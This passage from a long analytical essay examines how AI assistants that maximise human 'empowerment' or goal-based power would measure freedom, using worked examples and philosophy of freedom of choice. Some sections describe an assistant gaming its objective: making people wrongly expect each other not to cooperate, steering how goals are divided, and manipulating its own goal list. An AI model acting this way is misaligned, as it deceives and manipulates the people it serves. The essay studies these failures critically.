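To avoid these distortions, Heitzig and Potham propose in the 2026 appendix that every state in the model should be a goal. Nobody would then have to write a separate list. In the simplest case, each state has only one history that leads to it, and the score follows from a rule that works backwards from the end:

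2^W(s) = 1 + γ^ζ Σ P(s′)^ζ 2^W(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P(s′) is the probability that the person reaches s′ next if they try to, and γ is the discount for one step of delay. The 1 stands for the present state, which the person has already reached. When different histories can lead to the same state, each goal is instead a particular sequence of states from the present onwards. The rule also saves computation because the assistant no longer has to evaluate each goal separately.

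In a footnote to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham rejected the similar idea of using single final states as goals. They concluded that such goals are too specific for complex settings with several people, and that the resulting list "would not behave well under world model refinements". The 2026 appendix doesn't answer that objection.

The following example shows that the objection still applies. A woman makes one two-way choice a day for ten days, and her choices always work. There is no discount, and ζ is 2. The last column gives her empowerment over the whole sequence of states.

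| What the state records each day | Power with every state a goal | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Her choice | 11.0 bits | 10 bits |
| Her choice, and a second two-way choice she makes | 20.4 bits | 20 bits |
| Her choice, and whether it rains (even odds) | 3.46 bits | 10 bits |
| Her choice, and which of four things her friend does (even odds) | 1.00 bit | 10 bits |

Recording the weather lowers her score by more than seven bits, and recording what her friend does lowers it by ten. The proposal removes the goal list, but whoever defines the states again decides what counts. Its score is more sensitive to that decision than empowerment is, because extra detail can either raise or lower it.

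The proposal also brings back the problem of useless switches. With seven switches and three steps, the rule counts 585 possible sequences, or 9.19 bits. With four open rooms, it counts at most 28, or 4.81 bits, so an assistant that followed the rule would offer the switches rather than the rooms.

In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 experiment, the list of possible goals contained every open cell in a small grid. A robot and a person shared the grid, and a locked door stood between the person and a green square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know about the green square, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is a good result for an assistant that never guesses the person's goal, but the only goals the person could have were locations. The experiment doesn't test a list where some goals depend on what another person decides.

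### Habits, norms and other people's wishes

Even with a good goal list, the score depends on the model of how people behave. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the default behaviour that gave so little power to the woman who goes home out of habit also reflects social norms, so a norm could lower the scores of a whole group. If the default is that daughters look after their ageing parents whatever else they want, every daughter in the village gets a low probability of attaining anything else, even those who would leave tomorrow if they wanted to.

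Other people's habits can raise a person's score. The assistant has no beliefs about what others want, so it averages over all their possible goals. Suppose a husband has ten possible goals for the evening, equally likely in the model, and only one of them brings him home for dinner. His wife's chance of dinner with him is one in ten, which contributes 0.01 to her total, even if they have eaten together every night for thirty years because they both like to. If the model also includes his habit of coming home nine evenings in ten, whatever his goal, her chance rises to 0.91 and the contribution to 0.83. But if he could otherwise have attained any of his ten goals with certainty, the habit lowers his own score from 3.32 bits to 0.12.

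Neither version describes this marriage well. The spouses know they want the same thing, but the model draws each person's goal independently and can represent their regular dinners only as habit.

The way the model handles errors creates another problem. Heitzig and Potham often assume that people choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the chance that the action attains the goal and β measures how accurately the person chooses. With k actions that each attain a different goal, the score peaks when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). Adding more actions lowers the score because the extra mistakes outweigh the extra options. Heitzig and Potham present this as an advantage over empowerment, because an assistant would avoid overwhelming people with choices.

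But the error rate depends on how the designer divides the actions. Suppose e^β is 10, and a woman's only two goals are to be at home and to be out. If she has one action for each, she succeeds 10 times in 11 and scores 0.72 bits. If the designer splits being at home into eight pastimes, there are eight wrong actions when she wants to go out, and she succeeds only 10 times in 18. Her score falls to 0.36 bits because the model assumes that having more to do at home makes her more likely to stay there by mistake.

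People's beliefs about each other affect the score only through the goals they go on to attain. In a supplement to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham describe two people who can each cooperate or not. If both cooperate, each attains their goal with probability ¾. If only one does, that person's chance is ⅓ and the other succeeds for certain. Each does best to cooperate if they expect the other not to. An assistant could therefore raise their combined score by making each wrongly expect that the other won't cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about each other and how the model predicts they will behave.

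### Influence on the goal list

If a designer fixes the list of goals in advance, the assistant can't change it. But Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from language models, and they expect the assistant's models to be updated with observations of the world, which its own actions affect. If the assistant could influence the list this way, it could raise people's scores without helping them, by getting easily attained goals divided into more versions and goals that depend on other people into fewer. For example, it could encourage people to talk about twenty kinds of takeaway meal as twenty different things to want. Heitzig and Potham also suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to hold them, which would give the assistant a reason to influence what people want.

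The 2025 version of Heitzig and Potham's warning about "wishful thinking" concerned the training of the world model, particularly its assumptions about human behaviour. They added granularity and the choice of goals to the warning in 2026.

Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues (November 2026) go further and state that a robot maximising goal-based power can game the choice of its goal list. They announced a companion manuscript on this failure and an architectural change intended to fix it. No public version had turned up by early December 2026, so it isn't yet possible to judge how easily an assistant could game the list or whether the fix works.

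## Weighting options by similarity or importance

Economists ran into the problem of dividing up options in the 1990s, when they tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice each set gives a person. Economists usually value a set by its best option and ignore the rest. The new ranking was meant to also give weight to the options a person turns down, and an early theorem seemed to show that the only way to do this was to count the options in each set.

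### Three axioms that lead to counting

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that three plausible axioms leave only what they called the "naive principle" of counting the available options. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, sets the axioms out as follows:

- Anonymity. Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
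- Strict monotonicity. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence. Adding the same new option to two sets, or removing an option they share, doesn't change how they rank.

The proof also assumes that the ranking is transitive. By anonymity, {a} ties with {b}. Adding c to both gives a tie between {a, c} and {b, c}. In the same way, {c} ties with {d}, so {b, c} ties with {b, d}. Chains of such ties connect any two pairs, any two sets of three, and so on, so all sets of equal size tie. Monotonicity puts {a, b} above {a}, and independence extends this to larger sets, so each extra option raises a set in the ranking. Removing options from a larger set until it is the same size as a smaller one produces a set that ties with the smaller set and ranks below the original, so the larger set offers more freedom.

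In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of reachable states, so it ranks situations in the same order as the number itself. The three axioms, when applied to reachable states, therefore imply the same ranking as empowerment.

Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, give an example that makes the axioms harder to accept. A person who can travel only by blue car and a person who can travel only by train both have no choice, so it's reasonable to call them equally free. If both are also offered a red car, independence requires that they still be equally free, but a choice between a train and a red car seems to offer more than a choice between two colours of car.

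The red car example counts against independence but not against anonymity. Foster instead blames anonymity. He weakens the other two axioms in turn and finds that anonymity still allows only plain counting, counting up to some maximum, or treating all sets as equal. He also regards the half of independence that the example puts in doubt, the half about adding options, as fundamental to the idea of freedom.

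If independence is the mistake, an option's value depends on what else is in the set, so the ranking needs a measure of similarity. The ranking needs weights if anonymity is the mistake, because some options then count for more than others. Goal-based power is open to both objections, since it has an independence axiom and its requirement that all goals count alike plays the same role as anonymity. If the goals are "travel by red car", "travel by blue car" and "travel by train", being able to attain any two of them for certain is worth one bit, even when the two differ only in the color of the car.

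### Grouping and measuring distance

The simplest fix is to sort options into groups of similar ones and count the groups. Bervoets and Gravel report that the two economists who proved the counting theorem proposed this in 2000. The rule takes as given which pairs of options are similar, divides each set into the fewest groups whose members are all similar to one another, and ranks sets by their number of groups. The two cars form one group and the train another.

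We can apply the rule to the village example. The man can vary eight ties if he stays, or ten towns and one tie if he takes the job.

| Which outcomes count as similar | Groups if he stays | Groups if he takes the job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 256 | 20 |
| Same town, same number of ties kept | 9 | 20 |
| Same region (three in all), same number of ties kept | 9 | 6 |
| Same town | 1 | 10 |

The ranking changes with every row. When the groups don't overlap, as here, counting them is the same as merging states and computing empowerment on the coarser model, so the rule still has the problem it was meant to solve. Even the harmless-looking judgement of similarity in the second row assumes that keeping any four friends is much the same as keeping any other four.

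Similarity also comes in degrees, which a yes-or-no relation can't express. Bervoets and Gravel require only an ordering of pairs, such as that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, without specifying how much more. They show that, under three axioms, sets must be ranked by their two most dissimilar options. In their transport example, walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar pair, so a choice between those two counts as just as diverse as a choice that also includes a car and a bicycle. They call this the rule's biggest weakness. In the village example, the ranking depends on whether losing eight friends at once is a bigger change than moving to the most distant town and losing one. That comparison is at least about the man's life, but staying would rank just as high if he could only keep or lose all eight friends together.

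In *Freedom of Choice and Expected Compromise* (2010), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson proposed a measure that uses actual distances between outcomes. It is based on the distance from a random conceivable outcome, standing in for what the person might most want, to the closest available outcome. The smaller this distance is on average, the more freedom the set offers.

In the village example, suppose each tie that differs from the randomly chosen outcome adds one point to the man's compromise, and the wrong town adds d points. If he stays, he can match any combination of ties but has the wrong town nine times in ten, so his average compromise is 0.9d. If he takes the job, he can match any town and one tie, but the other seven ties have lapsed and each is wrong half the time, so his average compromise is 3.5. Staying offers more freedom if d is less than 3.89, which means the wrong town matters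 less than about four wrong ties.

This comparison changes little when the designer adds detail. Dividing the ten towns into 10,000 settlements, each as different from the others as two towns were, lowers the threshold from 3.89 to 3.50. Grading ties in five even steps from lapsed to close doesn't change the threshold, because the average distance from a lapsed tie is still half a point. By contrast, each of these refinements changed the empowerment scores by about ten bits.

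This stability comes from information that the set of options doesn't contain. Someone has to say how many friends a town is worth and list the conceivable outcomes and their odds. If the man would never want to lose a friend, the random outcome should always include all eight. Taking the job then means losing seven points, and staying offers more freedom for d up to 7.78.

### Noise as a hidden measure of similarity

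Empowerment doesn't account for distances between states. In a deterministic world, a choice between two neighbouring squares gives one bit of empowerment, the same as a choice between two continents. Bervoets and Gravel make the same criticism of the entropy formula biologists use to measure biodiversity, which gives a world divided equally between two species of fly the same score as one divided equally between chimpanzees and seahorses.

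Noise changes this when it makes some outcomes hard to tell apart as results of the person's choice. Consider a car-hire desk that sometimes hands over the wrong colour of car, while the train always runs as booked. If the colour is wrong with probability e, the choice between the two cars is worth 1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. Adding the train gives

E = log₂(1 + 2^(1 − H(e)))

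| How often the colour is wrong | Red or blue car | Red car or train | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
| One time in ten | 0.53 bits | 1 bit | 1.29 bits |
| One time in four | 0.19 bits | 1 bit | 1.10 bits |
| Half the time | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the first row, empowerment counts individual options. In the last, it merges the two cars and counts groups. In between, it treats the cars as partly similar. Independence fails with any noise, because the blue car alone and the train alone both score zero, but adding the red car to each gives the set with the train a higher score.

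On a continuous scale, the noise sets the size of an option. If a person can aim for any point on a road of length L, and ends up anywhere within a stretch of width w centred on that point with equal probability, the score is

E = log₂(1 + L/w)

whenever w divides L exactly. With a road of 15 kilometres and a stretch of one kilometre, that is 4 bits. Halving the width raises the score to 4.95 bits, and with no noise at all the score is infinite. A designer who adjusts the noise in a simulation, as Jung and colleagues did by trial and error, is therefore also deciding how far apart two outcomes must be to count separately.

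Noise can correct some of the distortions that fine detail causes. If the man with the job could choose his town but chance decided the settlement, his location would be worth 3.32 bits however finely the designer divided the map. But noise reflects how easily outcomes get mixed up, which has little to do with how similar they are in a person's life. A friendship that survives nine times in ten if the man makes an effort, and one time in ten if he doesn't, is worth 0.53 bits, the same as the two cars when the desk gets one colour in ten wrong. If all eight ties were like this, they would be worth 4.25 bits instead of 8. The value falls because the man can't be sure which outcome he will get, even though keeping a friend and losing one are not similar outcomes.

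### Traffic lights and worship

In *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), Charles Taylor argued that judging how free people are requires judging which of their purposes are significant. Theories of negative liberty define freedom as the absence of interference by others. Taylor compared London with Albania, where the communist government of the time had banned religion. Londoners could worship as they liked, but traffic lights, which were rare in Albania, and other rules restricted them many times a day. Adding up the restricted acts might therefore make Albania the freer country, which Taylor thought absurd.

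A badly chosen state representation produces the same absurd result when empowerment is measured in bits. Suppose the representation records whether a driver crosses each of twenty junctions immediately or a minute later, and whether she worships that day. Removing the traffic lights would increase her empowerment by up to twenty bits, while lifting a ban on worship would increase it by one.

Ian Carter, a political philosopher, replied in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that one can count options fairly without judging their significance. He identifies actions by their place in space and time, and measures freedom by how much physically possible action is open to a person. By this measure, traffic lights restrict fairly little, because each one holds a driver in one place for a short time, while a ban on religion rules out a huge range of movements, meetings and speech. The model in the driver's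 case counted a whole day's worship the same as one minute at a junction. If it had one yes-or-no choice per minute instead, the lights would remove 20 bits a day and a ban on prayer would remove 1,440.

The count now matches Taylor's judgement about London and Albania, but a ban on whistling would also reduce the count by 1,440 bits. Carter can accept this because he separates how much freedom people have from how valuable particular freedoms are to them. An assistant that maximised the amount of freedom would be indifferent between protecting prayer and protecting whistling.

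For empowerment, Carter's approach would mean recording locations in physical cells of equal size, so a designer could not divide the map finely where one person lives and coarsely where another does. Somebody who can go anywhere within 1,000 square kilometres would score 6.64 bits more for location than somebody confined to 10, whatever the size of the cells. Halving the width of the cells would add two bits to each score.

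But it would also add two bits for every object that a person can move independently. Someone who can move himself and nine tools would gain 20 bits each time, as long as he had enough time and actions to use the extra positions, while someone who can move only himself would gain two. The size of the cells could therefore still decide who ranks higher. Friendship would count only through the movements and sounds that go with it, and an apology would count for little because it involves so little physical change.

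### Whose preferences supply the weights

Economists have mostly based judgements of importance on preferences. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate choosing between teaching and civil engineering. If she is certain to prefer engineering, the usual economic method gives teaching no value, because she would never take it. If she might come to prefer either, having both is worth more than having one.

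His rule, which he calls effective freedom, starts with a list of all the preferences a person might turn out to have. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if, under every preference on the list, its best option is at least as good as the other set's best option. The economist Amartya Sen's stricter version requires that, for each option in the other set, the first set contain a single option that is at least as good under every preference.

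Neither rule can rank the man's two lives if his list includes both a preference for living in the capital above all else and a preference for keeping all eight friends above all else. Dividing towns or grading friendships doesn't change this. Leaving the lives unranked is reasonable, but it doesn't help an assistant that has to choose which one to make easier. Removing one of the two preferences can make a ranking possible, so whoever writes the list has a lot of influence over the result. Foster also describes a way to complete the ranking by counting, but this reduces to plain counting if the list contains every logically possible preference.

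Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, reviews the difficulties of choosing which preferences to use when ranking a person's freedom. Her example is Bob, who wants to be a doctor until a new government closes the medical schools, and who then comes to prefer farming. Under a ranking based on his actual preferences, Bob regains his freedom by changing his mind. Using the preferences a reasonable person could hold avoids this, but people disagree about what is reasonable. Deriving them from Bob's own deeper values requires knowledge that observers lack and Bob may lack too. Costella still uses actual preferences, but to identify which options let a person express something by choosing or rejecting them. For example, the option of leaving his village can matter to a man because he expresses something by rejecting it.

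### Weights from likely goals

Foster describes another way to complete the ranking, from the economist Kenneth Arrow. It gives each possible preference a probability and ranks sets by the expected value of their best option. Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar change to goal-based power. The assistant would start out ignorant of a person's goals, update its beliefs as it observed the person, and replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by those beliefs:

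W = log₂ Σ q(g) P(g)^ζ

Here q(g) is the probability that the person holds goal g, and these probabilities add up to one. A designer could set the assistant anywhere between only empowering people and only pursuing their likely goals by adjusting how fast it learns and forgets.

The weights keep the score from rising when one goal is split into several. In the earlier example, dividing "paid work" among five employers raised a woman's score from 2 bits to 3. If each of her four original goals has a weight of ¼, the five employers share the ¼ for paid work, and her score stays at zero, the maximum under this formula.

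However, weights slightly worsen the problem of details that other people decide. Without weights, replacing her goal of having a close friend with four versions that depend on the friend's decisions lowers her empowerment by 0.30 bits. If the four versions share the goal's weight equally, the loss is 0.39 bits. Leaving the weight on the goal as she holds it avoids this loss, but requires knowing what that goal is.

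The greater risk is to people whose goals the assistant predicts with high confidence. Suppose a woman can be at home or elsewhere, and the assistant assigns a 99 per cent probability to her wanting to be at home. Losing the ability to go elsewhere would lower her score by 0.014 bits, while losing the ability to be at home would lower it by 6.64. With equal weights, either loss would lower it by one bit. The weighting protects what she cares about if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the assistant will give up her ability to leave in exchange for almost any small improvement at home.

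This is the kind of error that empowerment was meant to avoid, and observation may not correct it. Once leaving is difficult, she will stay at home more, and an assistant that doesn't allow for the difficulty will become surer that she wants to stay, much as Bob came to prefer farming after the medical schools closed. Taking the weights from people in general would avoid learning from her constrained behaviour, but it would neglect unusual attachments. If one person in a thousand wants to live in a particular valley, losing the valley would lower empowerment by about 0.0014 bits for each of its inhabitants.

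### Whether the number of options matters in itself

All these repairs assume that freedom of choice is worth measuring in its own right. Gustafsson (2019), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that it has no value of its own. He sets out five conditions that he thinks would have to hold if it did:

- If rational people could prefer either of two options to the other, having both is better than having one.
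- Adding options that every rational person would rank below one already available is no improvement.
- Adding options never makes things worse.
- No set with a single option offers better freedom of choice than another set with a single option.
- The ranking is transitive.

Three options are enough to make the conditions conflict. Suppose rational people can disagree about whether to buy insurance or go without, but all would prefer free insurance to either. By the second and third conditions, free insurance alone offers freedom of choice as good as all three options together. Having all three options is at least as good as having to choose between buying and going without, which is better than having to buy. So having to accept free insurance offers better freedom of choice than having to buy insurance, even though neither involves a choice.

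Plain counting avoids the conflict by violating the second condition, since it rewards even options that nobody would want. Foster's rule violates the fourth. Gustafsson keeps all five and concludes that freedom of choice has only instrumental value, by helping people get better outcomes. If he is right, an assistant should care about the number of options only as far as it serves that purpose.

Many people seem to disagree with him, though the evidence comes from a narrow setting. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, including Brazil, China, Japan, Turkey and the United States. Participants made 15 comparisons between the insurance plans of two otherwise identical men who each needed a minor operation. Each plan offered one to three hospitals, each with percentage ratings for staff and comfort. For each comparison, participants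 said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better overall.

When judging freedom, 68 per cent of participants followed rules based mainly on the number of hospitals, and plain counting best fitted the judgements of 38 per cent. Similarity hardly affected these judgements. When the plan already had two hospitals, 73 per cent thought that adding an almost identical one increased freedom, compared with 75 per cent when the new one was clearly different. Even when the added hospital was rated 20 per cent for staff and 30 per cent for comfort, 55 per cent thought it increased freedom. Rules based on number were the most common in every country, ranging from 57 per cent of people in Japan and China to 81 per cent in Portugal, after adjusting for differences between the samples.

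Judgements of which plan was better overall were quite different. Only 16 per cent of participants judged mainly by the number of hospitals, while 37 per cent judged mainly by the best hospital. Only 25 per cent thought the very bad hospital improved a plan, and 28 per cent preferred the plan without it.

To find out whether people value freedom for its own sake, Ferreira and colleagues looked at cases where a participant thought one plan offered more freedom but its best hospital was no better than the other plan's. In 48 per cent of these cases, the participant still judged the freer plan better overall, and 85 per cent of the participants who faced such a case did so at least once. These participants did not always equate more freedom with more hospitals. When the extra hospital was the very bad one, at least a quarter of those who counted as valuing freedom had said that the plan with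 fewer hospitals offered more freedom.

The participants judged plans for other people, with nothing at stake for themselves, and no plan had more than three hospitals. The hospitals were already listed, so participants didn't have to decide what counted as one option. People who count three hospitals as three options might still disagree about whether eight friendships are eight options, one option or 256.

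## Whether attachment to people and places is still undercounted in a rich model

Suppose a designer settles those disagreements about as well as anyone could. The model records friendships, trust and what a particular valley makes possible. Its action set includes apologies and promises, its horizon runs to years, and it leaves out trivial options such as useless light switches. If devoted or settled people still score low, missing variables can't be the reason.

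### Friends who stay whatever happens

Suppose a woman's friend will certainly stay her friend if she treats her well, and will stay with probability q if she insults her. If the state records only whether they are still friends, the woman's empowerment is

E = log₂(1 + (1 − q) q^(q/(1 − q)))

| How often the friend stays after an insult | Empowerment from the friendship |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 bit |
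| Half the time | 0.32 bits |
| Nine times in ten | 0.05 bits |
| Always | 0 bits |

A friendship adds less to empowerment the more forgiving the friend is, and a friend who would stay through anything adds nothing, like the box that never moves. The woman with the secure friendship can only end up with a friend, which is one of the two outcomes open to the woman with the fragile friendship. Because her outcomes are a subset of the other woman's, no way of merging states can give her higher empowerment.

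Goal-based power handles this better. The woman in the earlier example, who had four attainable goals including keeping a close friend, scores 2 bits whether she has to work to keep the friend or couldn't lose her if she tried. If the friend would leave one year in five whatever she did, the score would fall to 1.86 bits, so security raises her score. But this depends on leaving "being rid of my friend" off the goal list. If the only two goals are keeping the friend and being rid of her, the secure friendship scores zero again and the one she has to work to keep scores one bit. Leaving that goal off is sensible, but it's a judgement about what people want.

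A defender of empowerment can reasonably reply that friends do things together. Suppose the woman decides one morning whether to tell her friend an unwelcome truth, then picks one of ten activities for the day, six of which need the friend. The state records whether she told the truth, whether they are still friends and what she did. With a secure friend she can reach 20 states, or 4.32 bits. With a friend who leaves on hearing the truth, she can reach ten states by keeping quiet and four by speaking, for 3.81 bits. If she could also end the fragile friendship without telling the truth, she would gain only four more states, for 4.17 bits. The secure friendship now gives her more empowerment because she can tell the truth and still choose the activities that need a friend.

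The result depends on the numbers. If there were ten solo activities instead of four, and she could also end the fragile friendship without a word, the fragile friendship would again score higher, at 5.17 bits to 5. Still, the reply shows that a secure tie can raise the score through what it makes possible, and that a model with only a yes-or-no variable for friendship misses this.

It's less clear that the reply covers the friendship itself. Suppose nine acquaintances would each join the woman in any of the six activities. If the state doesn't record who she is with, losing her friend doesn't reduce her empowerment. If it does, she starts with ten possible companions for six activities, plus four things to do alone, which makes 64 outcomes. Losing the friend leaves 58, which reduces her empowerment by 0.14 bits. Losing any one of the acquaintances would reduce it by the same amount.

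A defender of the rich model can add activities that no acquaintance could share, such as talking over a childhood that the person and the friend both remember. With six such activities, losing the friend lowers empowerment by 0.27 bits. This is an improvement, but adding activities can't fully solve the problem, because the measure counts only what the friend makes possible. Anyone who made the same number of things possible would be an equal replacement.

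### Power over a partner

Joint activities also need the other person to agree. The score rises as they agree more reliably, which leads to an uncomfortable result when the state includes the other person's life.

Suppose a man has eight ways to spend the evening, and the model of his wife's world includes his choice in its state. If he does as he likes, his evening adds nothing to her empowerment. If he does what she asks half the time and otherwise picks at random, it adds 0.78 bits. If he always obeys, it adds 3 bits. In a rich model that includes a partner's state, a person therefore has more empowerment when the partner is more obedient.

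Some supporters of empowerment accept that social influence is part of what it measures. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell writes that much of an agent's ability to control the future depends on other agents, so a drive for status and influence follows naturally. He goes further in a reply included in Steven Byrnes's *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022). He argues that an infant's general learning signal doesn't distinguish variables that represent the position of its limbs from variables that represent its parents' beliefs, and that the infant tries to control whichever ones matter. That may be a fair account of infancy, but most people would want an assistant to treat a user's husband differently from a part of the user's body.

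A natural repair is to count only outcomes that both people take part in and consent to. Suppose the man would gladly spend the evening with his wife in three of the eight ways. She then has three outcomes he consents to, or 1.58 bits. But if he is so eager to please that he would agree to anything, she has eight, or 3 bits. The filter removes outcomes she could force on him, but she still scores higher with a partner who never refuses.

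To tell whether a man agrees with his partner willingly or submits to her, the model would need to know what would have happened if he had said no. It would also need to know how he came to want what he wants, because she could have spent years shaping his wishes. Counting only the wishes he had before they met would exclude that influence, but it would also exclude most of the ways people change in a good marriage, where they pick up each other's tastes and come to want things neither would have wanted alone.

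In a later essay, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes looks for a definition that separates good counsel from manipulation and doesn't find one. He is concerned with AI systems that influence people, but the same difficulty arises between spouses. One approach compares what somebody wants with what they would have wanted without the conversation, but this treats true information as interference, since facts change people's aims too. Another approach identifies an agent as something whose ends are easier to predict than its means, but somebody brainwashed into a new goal, who then pursues it cleverly, would pass that test.

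Commenters on the essay object that there are plenty of clear cases, and that people can consent in advance to being influenced, as they do with a therapist. One commenter replies that a fair number of people who consent to therapy or coaching later feel manipulated. Clear cases would be enough for a designer who only wanted to exclude threats and lies, but they don't help much with a couple who have shaped each other for thirty years.

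Another approach is to score the couple as one agent. Cannell describes agency as fluid, counts organisations and groups as agents, and compares two closely coordinated agents to the two hemispheres of a brain. If husband and wife each have eight ways to spend the evening, the couple has 64 combinations, or 6 bits, whoever decides. Neither gains anything from the other's obedience, which is the purpose of this approach. But a couple in which one person makes every decision scores the same as one in which they decide together, so the measure could no longer detect domination within a family.

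### What only a commitment can reach

Another defence of attached lives is that commitment creates options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some relationships partly consist in what people refuse to trade. In his view, someone willing to consider what sum of money would make up for losing a friend doesn't understand friendship, and to that extent isn't capable of it. *What money can't buy*, a thesis that reconstructs the argument, says that a friend may judge it better to turn down a profitable act for a less profitable one, however large the sum.

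Some philosophers reply that a person could compare a friend with money, conclude that the friend is worth more than any amount, and still be a good friend. This may refute Raz's claim that the two can't be compared. But it doesn't refute the weaker claim that matters here, that a person who would give up any friendship for enough money can't have certain kinds of friendship.

This conflicts with empowerment less directly than it seems to. Raz's condition is about what a person is willing to do, while empowerment depends on what they could do. A man who would never leave his wife for money loses no empowerment through that unwillingness, just like the carer who could go but doesn't.

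The objective that an assistant maximises conflicts more with Raz's view. For somebody who can live in any of ten towns and can keep or lose one friend, the friendship is worth one bit, the same as ten more towns. The assistant therefore has a rate at which it would exchange the friend for places to live, even if loyalty means that the person has no such rate. An assistant that acted on this rate could leave the person with towns and no friend, though having such an assistant doesn't make anyone a worse friend.

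Commitments also take time, so some of their results are out of reach for anyone who starts now. Suppose the state records how many years in a row a person has worked the same land. Each year they either stay or move to new land, which resets the count to zero. With a five-year horizon, a newcomer can finish with any count from zero to five. A farmer who has already worked her land for twenty years can finish with any count from zero to four, or with 25. Only she can reach 25, but it counts as just one state, so both have six reachable states and score 2.58 bits.

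Long commitments raise the score only if they lead to more than one outcome. Suppose new land can grow any of three crops, land the same person has worked for twenty years can grow any of twelve, and the state also records the crop. The farmer can now reach 27 states (4.75 bits) and the newcomer 18 (4.17 bits). Many commitments widen the range of outcomes in this way. A couple married for thirty years can leave a sentence half finished or run a business without a contract, and two people who met last month can't do either within a year.

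A twenty-year horizon removes this advantage, as a long horizon did for the orchard and the bare field, and each of them can then reach 72 states. A long marriage would likewise score no higher than the ability to start one. But for a man of seventy, no horizon within his remaining life is long enough to include a new fifty-year marriage.

The farmer's commitment closes no options, because she can start again elsewhere whenever she likes. Other commitments open options only because they close some. Suppose a woman can live in any of ten towns, and her partner will put his savings into a joint business only if she gives up moving. If she could then take the business in sixteen distinguishable directions, committing would raise her empowerment score from 3.32 bits to 4. If there were only eight directions, it would lower her score to 3. Commitments can therefore create options, and a good model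 will include many that a crude one leaves out. But whether the new options outnumber the old ones depends on the commitment and on how finely the model divides each set, and there is no guarantee that they will for the commitments that matter most to people.

### Being able to stay and being unable to leave

A similar problem arises with a home place, which counts as only one place among many, however much it matters to someone. A person who can live in any of ten towns loses 0.15 bits of empowerment if one becomes off limits, whether it is the town where she was born or one she has never visited.

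The political philosopher Anna Stilz explains why losing a home is worse than that in *Occupancy Rights and the Wrong of Removal* (2013). People build their lives around what she calls located life plans. Their work, friendships, worship and projects depend on continued access to a particular place, so removal wrecks all of these at once. She argues that people with such plans have a right to live in that place and not to be removed, provided they didn't come to occupy it wrongfully.

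A rich model can include much of this. If the man with eight ties in his village is now free to stay or leave, he can live at home and keep any combination of the eight, or live in one of nine other towns and keep at most one particular tie. That makes 274 states in all. The table compares this case with those in which he has to leave or has to stay.

| What he can do | If the state records towns | If it records towns and ties |
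|---|---|---|
| Stay or leave | 3.32 bits | 8.10 bits |
| Only leave | 3.17 bits | 4.17 bits |
| Only stay | 0 bits | 8 bits |

If the model represents only towns, being forced out lowers his empowerment by 0.15 bits. If it also includes his ties, the loss is 3.93 bits, because his friendships depend on the place. On this point, a well-built model is consistent with Stilz's argument.

The last row shows a drawback of the richer model. Being unable to leave the village used to eliminate all of his empowerment, but now it reduces it by only 0.10 bits. An assistant maximizing his empowerment would trade his ability to leave for one more friendship that he could keep or let lapse. The complaint that empowerment undervalues home was aimed at crude models, but correcting them can produce a measure that barely changes when somebody is trapped.

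Stilz's right protects the ability to stay. It doesn't require anyone to be unable to leave, so it would be a mistake to defend that inability as part of defending rooted people. A carer whom nobody can replace lacks the option to leave that a man who stays by choice has, so a lower empowerment score for the carer is correct.

Richer variables still don't capture two parts of Stilz's case. First, a place can matter through a single plan. A widow may want only to live near her husband's grave, and that counts as one state however important it is to her. Second, the options in a new place aren't a substitute for the old ones. Suppose the authorities move the man out of his village for good, and one of the nine other towns has eight clubs that he could join or not. He could then reach 528 states, which gives him 9.04 bits of empowerment, more than he had before the eviction. For Stilz, even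 a generous resettlement wrongs people who had a life where they were.

A person may also be able to stay only as long as somebody else allows it. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Côté 2021) proposes a measure that gives an option more weight the more the world would have to change to make it unavailable. A tenant whose landlord could evict her at will would then have less freedom to stay than an owner, even if the landlord never evicts her. Empowerment gives the tenant and the owner the same score if the model predicts that the landlord will leave her alone. Côté's measure would also give more weight to the secure friendship, since everything the two friends can do together would be hard to take away, but it wouldn't make the widow's one option count for more than anyone else's.

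The opposite worry is that an assistant would oppose people using an option they have. *Reaction to "Empowerment is (almost) All We Need"* (2023) raises the possibility that an empowering AI might forbid people to live sub-optimally, for example by withdrawing to the mountains. Being able to move to the mountains raises a person's empowerment score, but once they have gone, their score may be low for years. Unless they can easily return, an assistant that maximises the score would preserve the option but try to keep them from using it.

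### When leaving is unthinkable

Some people are able to leave in every ordinary sense but can't bring themselves to do it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this volitional necessity in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982). His example is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said that he could do no other. Luther had the strength and the opportunity to recant, but what he cared about made him unable to will it, and he had no wish to care about anything else. Frankfurt contrasts this with addiction, since an addict may be fighting the desire that defeats him, while someone under volitional necessity is unwilling to oppose what constrains him.

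If leaving her valley is unthinkable for a woman in this sense, the model has to either count leaving as one of her options or leave it out. Côté thinks it's a mistake to treat options as simply available or not. He instead grades each one from 0 to 1 by the chance that the person would succeed in doing it if they intended to, and measures the person's freedom by adding up the grades.

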